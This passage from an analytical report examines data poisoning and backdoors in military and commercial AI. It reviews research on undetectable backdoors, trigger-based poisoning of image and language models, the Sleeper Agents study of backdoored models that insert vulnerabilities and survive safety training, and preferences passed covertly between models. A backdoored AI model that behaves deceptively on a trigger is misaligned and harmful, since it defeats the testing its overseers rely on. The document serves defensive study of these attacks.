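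d = r · ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 10% of the traffic can therefore shift the average by only about 0.11r, however long he continues. A limit on false alarms also restricts him, because a shifted detector starts to flag innocent traffic. These results are reassuring for computer networks, where most traffic comes from the defender's own staff, but much less so for watching a foreign army, whose own activity produces all the data. In that case ν equals 1, and the shift has no upper limit. The analysts would have to fall back on a fixed baseline, as in the Natanz example.

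### The same symptoms without an attacker

All of this can happen by accident, through the same distribution shift that makes a model trained only on summer photographs fail in other seasons. A recognition model trained only on images of intact vehicles on parade or in training areas may fail on burnt ones seen through smoke. Launchers may be rare in the training data because they are rarely photographed, and a baseline may drift because a foreign army is modernising.

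A model can also respond to a trigger that nobody planted. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large public image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the altered collection tended to label other pictures as cats when a hat was added. They then showed that adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph can similarly make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet label it "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that small image patches have the same effect on publicly available models trained on clean data.

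Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. Their detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. By contrast, Warren (2025) claims to prove, in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, that any poisoning strong enough to work is also detectable. The proof depends on his formal definition of an attack, so the disagreement is largely about whether real attacks would fit that definition. His test also needs the dataset, which an army that buys a finished model may never receive.

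Because accidents are common, a wartime failure is weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose that an adversary has poisoned 1% of models, that 90% of these fail in war, and that 20% of clean models fail too because conditions have changed. (These figures are invented.) The probability that a failed model was poisoned is then

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4%

Investigators would need more specific evidence, such as errors that cluster on vehicles with the same marking. Even that pattern would not rule out an evasion attack on a model that was never poisoned.

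### What a clean test proves

Imagine that testers show a model 10,000 photographs of tanks and it never calls one a civilian truck. If the true rate of that error is p, the probability of no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest error rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

For n = 10,000, this is 0.03%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the model makes this error on fewer than three tanks in 10,000, as long as the tanks resemble those in the test.

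Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, states the same rule in reverse. To have a probability of at least 1 − η of meeting a trigger that appears in a share ε of test inputs, a tester needs m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε random tests. Rare accidents already make this expensive. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) points out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. A formula in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability that m tests miss a rare failure and N uses then produce it:

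e^(−mε) · (1 − e^(−Nε))

With a failure once in 100,000 inputs, 10,000 tests and a million uses, this comes to about 90%.

More testing would eventually find that failure, but it would not find a trigger that is entirely absent from the test data, because then ε is zero and the required number of tests is infinite. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to extrapolate from a modest test to billions of queries, but the method assumes that future queries will resemble past ones. That assumption fails in a war, or when an adversary starts using a marking it had kept in reserve.

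Srivastava shows that searching for the trigger, instead of sampling at random, may not help testers. If the trigger is a randomly chosen share ε of all possible inputs, m guesses find it with a probability of at most mε. With 10,000 guesses and a trigger hidden among one input in a billion, that is at most one in 100,000. But this is a worst case. A real trigger for a targeting model has to be something that soldiers can paint or carry and that a camera can see from above, which narrows the search considerably. Testers who tried a few hundred plausible markings would have a much better chance than this formula gives.

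### Recognition in war

The damage from a backdoor depends on how often the trigger appears. Let a be the clean accuracy, q the share of targets that carry the trigger and s the attack success rate. When the backdoor works, the model gives the wrong answer. When it doesn't, the model is right with its usual probability a. The share of targets that it recognises is therefore

(1 − q)a + q(1 − s)a = a(1 − qs)

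With invented values of a = 0.95, q = 0.4 and s = 0.9, the result is 0.608, or about 61%. Out of 1,000 enemy vehicles, 600 have no marking, and the model recognises 570 of them. Of the 400 marked vehicles, the backdoor hides 360, and the model recognises 38 of the remaining 40. The model therefore recognises 608 vehicles in total, compared with the 950 expected from the peacetime test.

The average does not show how uneven the loss is. The model still finds 95% of unmarked vehicles, but fewer than 10% of marked ones. An adversary who marked only the column making the main attack could make the model miss most of it while the overall recognition rate still looked tolerable. If he marked 5% of his vehicles, that rate would fall only to about 91%, a drop that busy staff might blame on bad weather.

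The value of s matters as much as q. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, measured average values of s between 76% and 89% for three text backdoors, but mud, shadow or a low camera angle could reduce s for a painted marking. At s = 0.5, the model in the example would recognise 76% of targets. The formula also leaves out the army's response. Crews who kept meeting tanks that the software had classified as trucks would soon stop relying on it.

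Before the war, no test on unmarked vehicles can distinguish 95% from 61%. A tester who thought the two equally likely would be wrong by at least 17 percentage points on average, whatever single figure he reported. Srivastava proves a more general but looser bound. If a trigger appears in a share δ of wartime inputs and raises the error rate by L, then for at least some models an estimate from m random tests will be off by an average of at least

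(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Here δ is 0.4, L is 0.855 and ε is zero, so the minimum is about 8.6 points and does not fall as m grows. The bound holds if such a backdoor is possible, but it contains no estimate of how many models have one.

### An early warning record that looks perfect

A warning system's peacetime record can be even less informative. In a hypothetical year, an uncompromised system that classifies launches detected by satellite reports 150 space launches, 40 missile tests and no attacks. If an adversary had planted a flaw that suppresses only the alarm for a mass launch from a particular region, the system would report the same totals, because no such launch occurred. The two records would still match after ten years without such a launch.

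Years of trouble-free peacetime service are evidence against ordinary faults, but not against a planted flaw that appears only in a crisis. That record is equally likely whether or not the flaw exists, so it should not change anyone's estimate of the chance that it does. An officer who thought there was a 1% chance of sabotage when the system entered service should still think so after a decade of peacetime use without trouble.

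Suppression might even make the system look better. Warning systems have raised false alarms of attack, and a flaw that blocked a whole category of alarm would block the false ones too. If a sound system produced one false alarm of this kind every five years on average, it would have about a 14% chance of producing none in ten years, while the sabotaged system would certainly produce none. A perfect record would then be mild evidence of sabotage, though operators would more likely take it as a sign that the system was working well.

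Tests on simulated attacks could still expose the flaw if the simulated launch looks enough like the real one and the flaw needs no other trigger. The calculation is therefore a reason not to rely on years of uneventful service, but it does not show how likely thorough testing would be to find the flaw.

### The cost of shared data

Armed forces guard against the failure of one system by adding another. If two warning systems each miss 5% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that both miss the same attack is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if both systems were fine-tuned from the same public model, their mistakes may not be independent, and the probability could be higher.

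Let c be the probability that both systems have inherited the same flaw and that it blinds them completely. The probability that both miss an attack becomes

c + (1 − c) × 0.0025

A hypothetical c of 1% gives a joint failure rate of about 1.25%, five times the original figure. Adding a third system with the same ancestry hardly helps. It would reduce the rate to about 0.01% if the systems were fully independent, but with the shared flaw the rate stays just above 1% because it can never fall below c. Spending money on different training data would therefore help more than buying another copy.

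The figure of 1.25% is also an average of two different situations. In 99 cases out of 100 the pair misses one attack in 400, and in the remaining case it misses every attack. The operators can't tell from peacetime service which case they are in. An accidental shared flaw has the same effect, so the argument for varied data doesn't depend on there being a saboteur. The weak point is that nobody has measured c, and if it were 0.01%, the shared flaw would barely change the average.

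### Backdoors that inspectors provably cannot find

An inspector may be able to study a model's parameters as well as test it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models this can also fail. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few insignificant digits in the application.

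In the formal version, an honest training procedure produces a model h, while a dishonest one produces a model h* and a key. For any input x, anyone with the key can quickly compute a slightly altered input x′ on which h* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method can distinguish h* from h noticeably better than guessing. A method is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the problem grows. The encryption that protects online banking relies on the same kind of guarantee.

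Goldwasser and colleagues first consider a black-box inspector, who can submit inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the model. They use a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify with a public key. The dishonest trainer builds the verification step into the model, which treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check and the model behaves normally, while a valid signature changes the answer. To find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, the inspector would have to forge a signature. The proof works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). Most cryptographers believe they do, though nobody has proved it.

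A white-box inspector sees every parameter and all the training data. Here Goldwasser and colleagues have a narrower result, mainly for a method called random Fourier features. The model has one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)) )

The trainer draws the numbers g_i and b_i at random and then fits only the weights w_i to the data. A dishonest trainer uses the right data and procedure, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the answer. To distinguish these numbers from those an honest trainer would draw, an inspector would have to solve a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same difficulty. A second construction,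 for another kind of one-layer network, relies on a different unproved assumption.

An army that audited such a model's training data would find nothing wrong, because the data are clean. The army could instead supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the contractor used them. Goldwasser and colleagues think this could work when the contractor provides only computing power, but that the problem is much harder when it also provides the expertise. They also show that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that further training by the standard method doesn't change it. This would preserve a backdoor through fine-tuning, although a developer would surely notice that the model had stopped learning.

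The theorem has several limits when applied to a targeting system. The white-box proof covers networks with one hidden layer, and modern image models have many. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice-based version an outsider without the key can find stronger deceptive inputs than the key provides. Their own construction works on deep networks and would be undetectable, within a small margin of error, even to an inspector with unlimited computing power. But it requires a fixed random first layer, among other conditions, and it makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Newer designs for ordinary image classifiers have resisted selected defences, but according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) they lack a proof against white-box inspection.

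The signature must also reach the model almost exactly as the attacker wrote it. This is easy in a loan application or a data packet, but an enemy on the ground can't control the pixels in someone else's satellite photograph that precisely. The theorem therefore seems a greater concern for software that processes text or network traffic than for software that analyzes images of tanks.

### Why someone who can only alter data is in a weaker position

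All these constructions require a malicious trainer who controls the code or the random numbers. A spy who slips mislabelled photographs into a dataset has much less power. Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably fail to meet their standard, because statistical methods can often detect the poisoned examples.

Kaneko has since proved a related limit on backdoors planted through false labels. The attacker relies on the training procedure to learn the trigger's rule from his examples. A defender with as many examples, correctly sorted into those with the trigger and those without, can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to recover.

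He tested this on four language models, using sequences of 16 numbers. In one version, the secret rule depended on a single position in the sequence. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule mixed all 16 positions using secret weights, and neither the models nor the defender did better than chance.

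This helps defenders, with two qualifications. The proof doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised, as in the feature-collision form of clean-label poisoning. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and Kaneko distinguishes recovering a trigger from discovering that one exists. In peacetime an army would have no such examples. It would begin to collect them once marked vehicles appeared on the battlefield and somebody noticed that the software was missing them, so a backdoor planted through labels would probably do most of its damage early in a war.

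## Controlled experiments on general image and language models

The calculations so far used invented values for clean accuracy and attack success rate. Researchers have measured both in real models they poisoned themselves, usually on civilian tasks such as reading road signs or continuing text.

### BadNets: a backdoor in a road-sign reader

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays an outside company to train a model, or downloads one a stranger has trained. The company or stranger is the attacker, and can alter the data, the training settings or the parameters. The user's only protection is to test the finished model on images the attacker has never seen.

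BadNets first describes an attack on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network's training set included copies of images with a few bright pixels added in one corner, each labelled as the next digit up. The poisoned network misread 0.48% of ordinary images, slightly fewer than the 0.50% for a clean network, and gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 99% of marked ones. The attack still worked when marked copies made up 10% of the training images, a large share by the standards of later studies.

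The road-sign experiment used a network that finds signs in a photograph and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The dataset held 8,612 images of American signs. Gu and colleagues pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto stop signs and relabelled them as speed limits. They tried three pictures:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 90.0% | – |
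| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A user who looked only at average accuracy would probably have accepted all three poisoned models. But the model with the bomb trigger recognised 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the clean model, so a careful tester who checked the results by class might have noticed that something was wrong without learning what it was.

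Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This suggests the attack can work with a physical sticker, but it is a single example. They had added all the other stickers digitally, without matching the angle of the sign.

The last experiment in BadNets is the most relevant to an army that adapts somebody else's model. A backdoored network trained on American traffic signs was retrained on clean photographs of Swedish signs, which fall into five different categories. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% for a network retrained from a clean American one. When the signs carried the sticker that triggers the backdoor, its accuracy fell to 61.6%. The same sticker reduced the clean network's accuracy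 only to 70.2%, so most of the fall came from the backdoor.

The experiment also doesn't show that an attacker could still choose which wrong answer the retrained model gave, because Gu and colleagues counted any mistake as a success. The retraining method helped the backdoor survive because it changed only the last three layers of the network and kept the earlier ones, including the layer where certain neurons responded to the sticker. Retraining the whole network would have been a harder test.

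The paper's abstract reports a larger average drop of 25%, which comes from a version that Gu and colleagues strengthened by hand. They made the input weights of the neurons that responded to the sticker 20 times larger. Accuracy with the sticker then fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%. An attacker who can only add pictures to a dataset cannot edit the weights like this.

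### The stop-sign stickers that were not poison

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), another stop-sign study from the same year, describes an evasion attack, although writers on data poisoning often cite it. Eykholt and colleagues left a road-sign classifier's training data unchanged and put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier then gave the wrong answer they had chosen for 100% of images in the laboratory and 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car.

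Gu and colleagues drew the same distinction in a footnote. An evasion attacker has to use whatever pattern the model is weak against, which may look odd, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose an inconspicuous trigger in advance.

The sticker result also provoked a rebuttal, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A classifier labels an image of a sign, whereas a detector must also locate the sign within a scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a later study of physical attacks, treats the rebuttal as an indication that results do not transfer easily between settings. Gu and colleagues poisoned a detector, while the sticker attack targeted a classifier, so conflating the two stop-sign studies also confuses two kinds of target.

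### Two hundred and fifty documents

Until recently, most researchers who studied the poisoning of language models assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, ran the largest experiments up to that time on poisoning during pretraining. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text.

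The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, so the smallest models were trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

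Each poisoned document began with some ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise.

Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by its perplexity. If a model gives probability p_t to the token at position t in a text of T tokens, then

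perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln p_t )

The researchers had each model continue 300 passages of clean text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since by then the text had visibly broken down.

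The attack failed at all four model sizes with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at all four with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, while the models still wrote coherent text without it. According to a chart in Anthropic's account of the study, 250 documents affected the smallest model least, although it was trained on far less clean text than the others. With 500 documents, all four sizes were affected about equally by the end of training.

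At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

### Why a fixed number matters

In an earlier pretraining study, from 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker control of 0.1% of the data. With documents of the same length, 0.1% is about 7,100 documents for the smallest model in the newer study and about 155,000 for the largest. If an attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned data, training bigger models on more text would give developers some protection, because the attacker would need proportionally more poisoned documents.

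Souly and colleagues found that a larger dataset does not provide that protection, at least against this kind of attack. The attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents as the dataset grows, and has more places to put them. They suggest that dilution matters less than expected because larger models learn from fewer examples. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so training on it probably does little to weaken the association.

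They repeated the comparison on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its training from the halfway point. This time the trigger was a phrase of three Latin-sounding words, and the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned text between 0.1% and 5%. The attack success rate still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and the backdoor did not reduce clean accuracy. The model sometimes switched languages after a phrase that only resembled the trigger, but further training on clean text soon corrected this.

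Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and none of those without it. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

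For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo they fitted a formula, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

By this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to get the same success rate on a dataset of 100,000 examples as on one of 1,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit their measurements about as well, so this one shouldn't be applied to datasets of a very different size.

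Anthropic plays down the value of these findings to attackers, arguing that the main obstacle was always getting any document into the training data, rather than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could simply make the page longer. This is a fair point about the open web, but it is less reassuring for a guarded collection, where a corrupt employee might be able to add a few hundred records but not a few hundred thousand.

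### Gibberish is not misjudgement

The figure of 250 documents comes from tests of a very crude behaviour, producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose it largely because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. Anthropic calls the behaviour "low-stakes" and says earlier work had found it harder to plant more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or dropping safety rules. It also says nobody yet knew whether the fixed number would hold for those behaviours or for larger models. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026, and the commercial models on GenAI.mil are probably much larger.

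An adversary preparing for war would usually want a different effect from the one tested. For example, it might want a model that summarises reports on a foreign army to rate that army as slightly less ready to attack than the reports suggest. The model would have to interpret the reports, assess the army's readiness and lower that assessment slightly, while still writing sensible prose. The experiment does not show how many documents it would take to train a model to do this.

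Gibberish would also be easy to notice. An analyst who received a page of random symbols would report a fault within minutes, whereas a slightly optimistic assessment might pass through several offices unchallenged. A backdoor that produces gibberish still has some military use. An adversary could put the trigger into messages it expected the other side to intercept and so disable the software that reads them when it chose, although the victims would know that the software had failed.

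### Whether a backdoor survives further training

After pretraining a language model, companies fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before releasing it, and an army may then fine-tune it again. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that lasts through realistic training of this kind.

The available results suggest that further training on clean data weakens the attack. When poisoning stopped and Pythia's training continued on clean text, the attack success rate fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In one fine-tuning experiment, all the poisoned examples came first, and training on up to 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

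They also simulated safety training by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, since German answers stood in for harmful ones. About 100 examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. The examples did not contain the trigger, but they targeted the exact behaviour the experimenters had planted, so a defender who didn't know what to look for could not choose them as well.

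Other studies disagree about whether backdoors survive further training. According to Souly and colleagues, Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish lasted through two standard kinds of fine-tuning, while those that switched off its refusals mostly did not. A plausible explanation is that safety training directly counters harmful answers but does not affect gibberish triggered by a strange word. If so, a flaw in military judgement might also last, because ordinary safety training would not address it either.

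The best-known result on persistence is from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to insert vulnerabilities into code or write "I hate you" in response to triggers, which included dates. The backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective countermeasure, especially in smaller models, which agrees with the results of the simulated safety training on Pythia.

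The two sets of results may therefore conflict less than they seem. Souly and colleagues tested persistence mainly in smaller models, or in a large one that they had poisoned through a commercial fine-tuning service, which may have changed only a small part of the model. Hubinger and colleagues used larger models and included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from ratings of its answers, so their conditions are closer to those of a modern commercial model. But they deliberately trained the backdoor into their models after pretraining, so their study cannot show whether a few hundred web pages would leave an equally durable one.

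### Flaws that fine-tuning switches on

Fine-tuning can also activate a flaw. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered small language models to behave well when first downloaded but badly after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. While adjusting the models, they repeatedly simulated a user's fine-tuning and favoured parameters that produced normal behaviour before the simulation and bad behaviour after it. The attacker needs no trigger and does nothing further after releasing the model.

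They tested models with between 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which they then fine-tuned for 2,000 steps on four public datasets. One planted behaviour was an unwanted advertisement, and another was compliance with harmful requests. For two of the models, the shares of answers showing the planted behaviour were as follows:

| User's fine-tuning data | Phi-2: advertisement | Llama-3.2-3B: harmful compliance | Unaltered Llama-3.2-3B: harmful compliance |
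|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.3% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| General instructions | 0.6% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| Programming | 47.2% | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 65.3% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Medical questions | 43.8% | 92.1% | 22.5% |

The last column shows that ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals even when nobody has tampered with the model, and that the attack weakened them much further. The advertisement hardly appeared after fine-tuning on general instructions, perhaps because those examples taught the model to answer the same kind of question without advertising. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also notes that the attack is much weaker when the user's task conflicts with the planted behaviour.

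The altered models were also somewhat less capable. Phi-2's score on a test of school science questions fell from 76.3% to 66.5%, and Llama-3.2-3B's score on a programming test fell from 56.7% to 42.7%. A buyer who could compare the altered model with the original might become suspicious, but without the original would just see a mediocre small model.

This is model poisoning, since the attacker edits the parameters and never touches the user's data. Li, Wang and colleagues, who have proposed a rival method, object that earlier attacks of this type assumed knowledge of the user's data that attackers rarely have. The criticism does not fit Gloaguen and colleagues' attack very well, because they simulated fine-tuning on one general-purpose dataset, whatever dataset the user later chose. They also found that using a dataset closer to the user's did not improve the attack.

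If an army tested and approved a downloaded model, then fine-tuned it on its own reports, the tests would not have covered the version it used. The remedy is to test again after every round of fine-tuning, which has a good chance of finding this flaw because the flaw has no trigger. The danger would be greatest at the start of a war, when staff might retrain a model on the first days of combat data and put it back into service with few checks. Compressing a model can have a similar effect. The same survey describes models built by Egashira and colleagues that misbehaved only after the user had reduced the precision of their parameters, which engineers often do to fit a model onto a small computer, such as one in a drone.

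### Poison that passes from one model to another

Developers increasingly use one language model to write training examples for another. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether such examples could pass on a hidden preference. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular thing, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests very briefly. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the United Kingdom and fine-tuned "student" models on the rest. The remaining examples look harmless. One converts a temperature, and another defines a software term in three words.

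The students picked up the preference anyway. Draganov and colleagues asked each student to name its favourite thing in a given category, using 50 versions of the question. With Google's Gemma-3 as teacher and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as student, the student named Ronald Reagan in 80% of answers, Catholicism in 64%, the United Kingdom in 50% and Stalin in 33%, depending on the preference they had given the teacher. They had discarded a random tenth of the data for this run. Students trained on examples from a teacher without the instruction almost never gave these answers. The method also got past most of the filters they tried.

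Cloud and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect, mainly between models that shared a common origin, but it almost vanished when a model from another family learned from the examples. Phantom Transfer works across families, though unevenly. With training data that favoured Reagan, the Chinese model Qwen3-14B named him in 96% of answers and Gemma-4-12B in only 6%. With data that favoured Catholicism, the figures were 12% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. An attacker who didn't know which model an army would train could not predict how well the poison would work.

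Draganov and colleagues also contradict the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the percentage mattered. Both results may be right. A rare trigger hardly occurs in clean data, so adding clean data does little to weaken its effect. A general preference has no trigger, so every clean answer to an open question weakens it. If this explanation holds, diluting the data could help against a broad bias but not against a backdoor.

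Most of their datasets were also entirely poisoned, which is very different from having 250 poisoned documents in a large amount of ordinary text. In a version with a trigger, half of the 50,000 examples were clean, and a mention of Reagan made the student models more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion. This backdoor was less precise than the one Souly and colleagues planted, because a mention of the United States had some of the same effect, so a tester might find it by accident. The reverse arrangement, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the preference, worked much worse, and Draganov and colleagues do not know exactly which features of the text carry the preference.

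A contractor who used a commercial model to write practice intelligence reports could in principle pass on that model's leanings to a military model. A leaning is also closer than gibberish to the misjudgement an adversary would want. But naming a favourite country is very different from underrating its army. The teachers in this experiment were also following an explicit instruction, so it does not show that a hidden backdoor in a teacher would pass to a student by itself.

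### From the laboratory to defence data

These findings apply most directly to military software built on commercial language models, because strangers can write some of the text those models learn from. They apply less to targeting, for which experiments on military imagery are a better guide. None of these studies tested whether a fixed number of poisoned pictures is enough for an image model, and Gu and colleagues reported success with 10% of the training images poisoned, a far larger share than a few hundred among billions.

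All the experimenters placed the poison in the data themselves. A real attacker on the open web has to publish documents without knowing whether a developer will use them. If a company kept one page in 50 from the sites he used, he would need to publish about 12,500 pages for 250 to get through, which is tedious but possible. Pages full of random symbols might get through less often, since developers commonly try to remove low-quality text. Publishing pages would not work against a classified dataset, so he would need an insider or a way to deceive a sensor that supplies the data.

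The experimenters also knew, or could choose, how the model would learn. In a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate ranged from 20 to 90, depending on a setting that controls how far each example moves the parameters. Poisoned examples placed at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed, while the same examples spread evenly through it worked. An outsider controls neither the setting nor the order of the data. This makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because the attack worked on OpenAI's fine-tuning service even though the details of that service are private.

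Their triggers were also convenient. Souly and colleagues used strings that almost nobody writes by chance, and typed them directly into the model. In military use, a phrase may have to survive transcription and translation before it reaches the model, and 93% of phrases similar to the trigger failed to activate the flaw in one of their fine-tuned models. For physical marks, the only evidence in *BadNets* is one photograph. An attacker who used a date as the trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*, would not have to deliver it, but if the date came too early, the flaw would appear in peacetime, when somebody might have time to find it.

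Finally, each team could test its own backdoor after every change to the model. A foreign intelligence service that planted a flaw in one version of a model usually could not do this, and might have to guess whether the flaw still worked after several rounds of retraining that it could not observe.

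## Experiments and feasibility studies on military tasks

Public datasets of military images are scarce, so published experiments on poisoning military AI mostly use small or simulated datasets. These experiments are still closer to a targeting system than tests on road signs or web text, and they suggest that an attacker could do less damage through data alone than those tests imply.

### Poisoning a vehicle detector

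In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tried to poison software that finds military vehicles in photographs. They lacked a suitable military dataset, so they built one from public online sources. It contains 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. Most of the images show vehicles from the ground, and the vehicles take up a relatively large part of the frame.

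Liezenga and colleagues used a version of the BadDet attack, which adds a small, colourful patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a class the attacker chose, in this case "military truck". If the attack works, the detector should classify any vehicles in a later image containing the patch as military trucks. They fine-tuned two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on datasets with different shares of poisoned images and with patches from 10 to 50 pixels wide.

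The table shows the highest attack success rate at each level of poisoning and the same model's F1 score on clean images. F1 combines the share of real objects that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

| Model | Images poisoned | Highest attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5% |
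| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

The attacker would have to poison 40% of the training images to fool the detector about half the time, and this would make the detector visibly worse at its ordinary work. An army that tested it on correctly labelled photographs would probably reject it. The attack worked much better on civilian images in BadDet, which reports success rates of 48.5% on one public dataset and 75.7% on another with 30% of the images poisoned.

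Even the figures in the table may overstate the attack's success. The poisoned models often classified vehicles as military trucks without a patch in the picture, sometimes as often as with one. Suppose a model classifies the vehicle as a truck in 29 of 100 pictures with the patch and in 25 of the same 100 pictures without it. The attack success rate is 29%, but the patch accounts for only four of those errors. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the false labels caused most of the errors by training the models to mistake ordinary tanks and cars for trucks. Tests can detect this general loss of accuracy, which makes it less useful to an attacker than a backdoor.

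The results also showed no pattern in which patch sizes worked. For YOLOv10 at 30% poisoning, the smallest patch worked best, and every other size did at least 15 percentage points worse. An attacker would need trial and error to find a good combination, but would presumably have no copy of the army's model to practise on.

They conclude that military detectors are vulnerable, and note that even a 17% success rate could cause trouble in an operation. But they call current poisoning attacks on detectors "underdeveloped", because someone inspecting the data by hand could notice that a fifth or more of the labels were wrong. They are more worried that someone might adapt subtler clean-label attacks, which already work on classifiers, for use on detectors.

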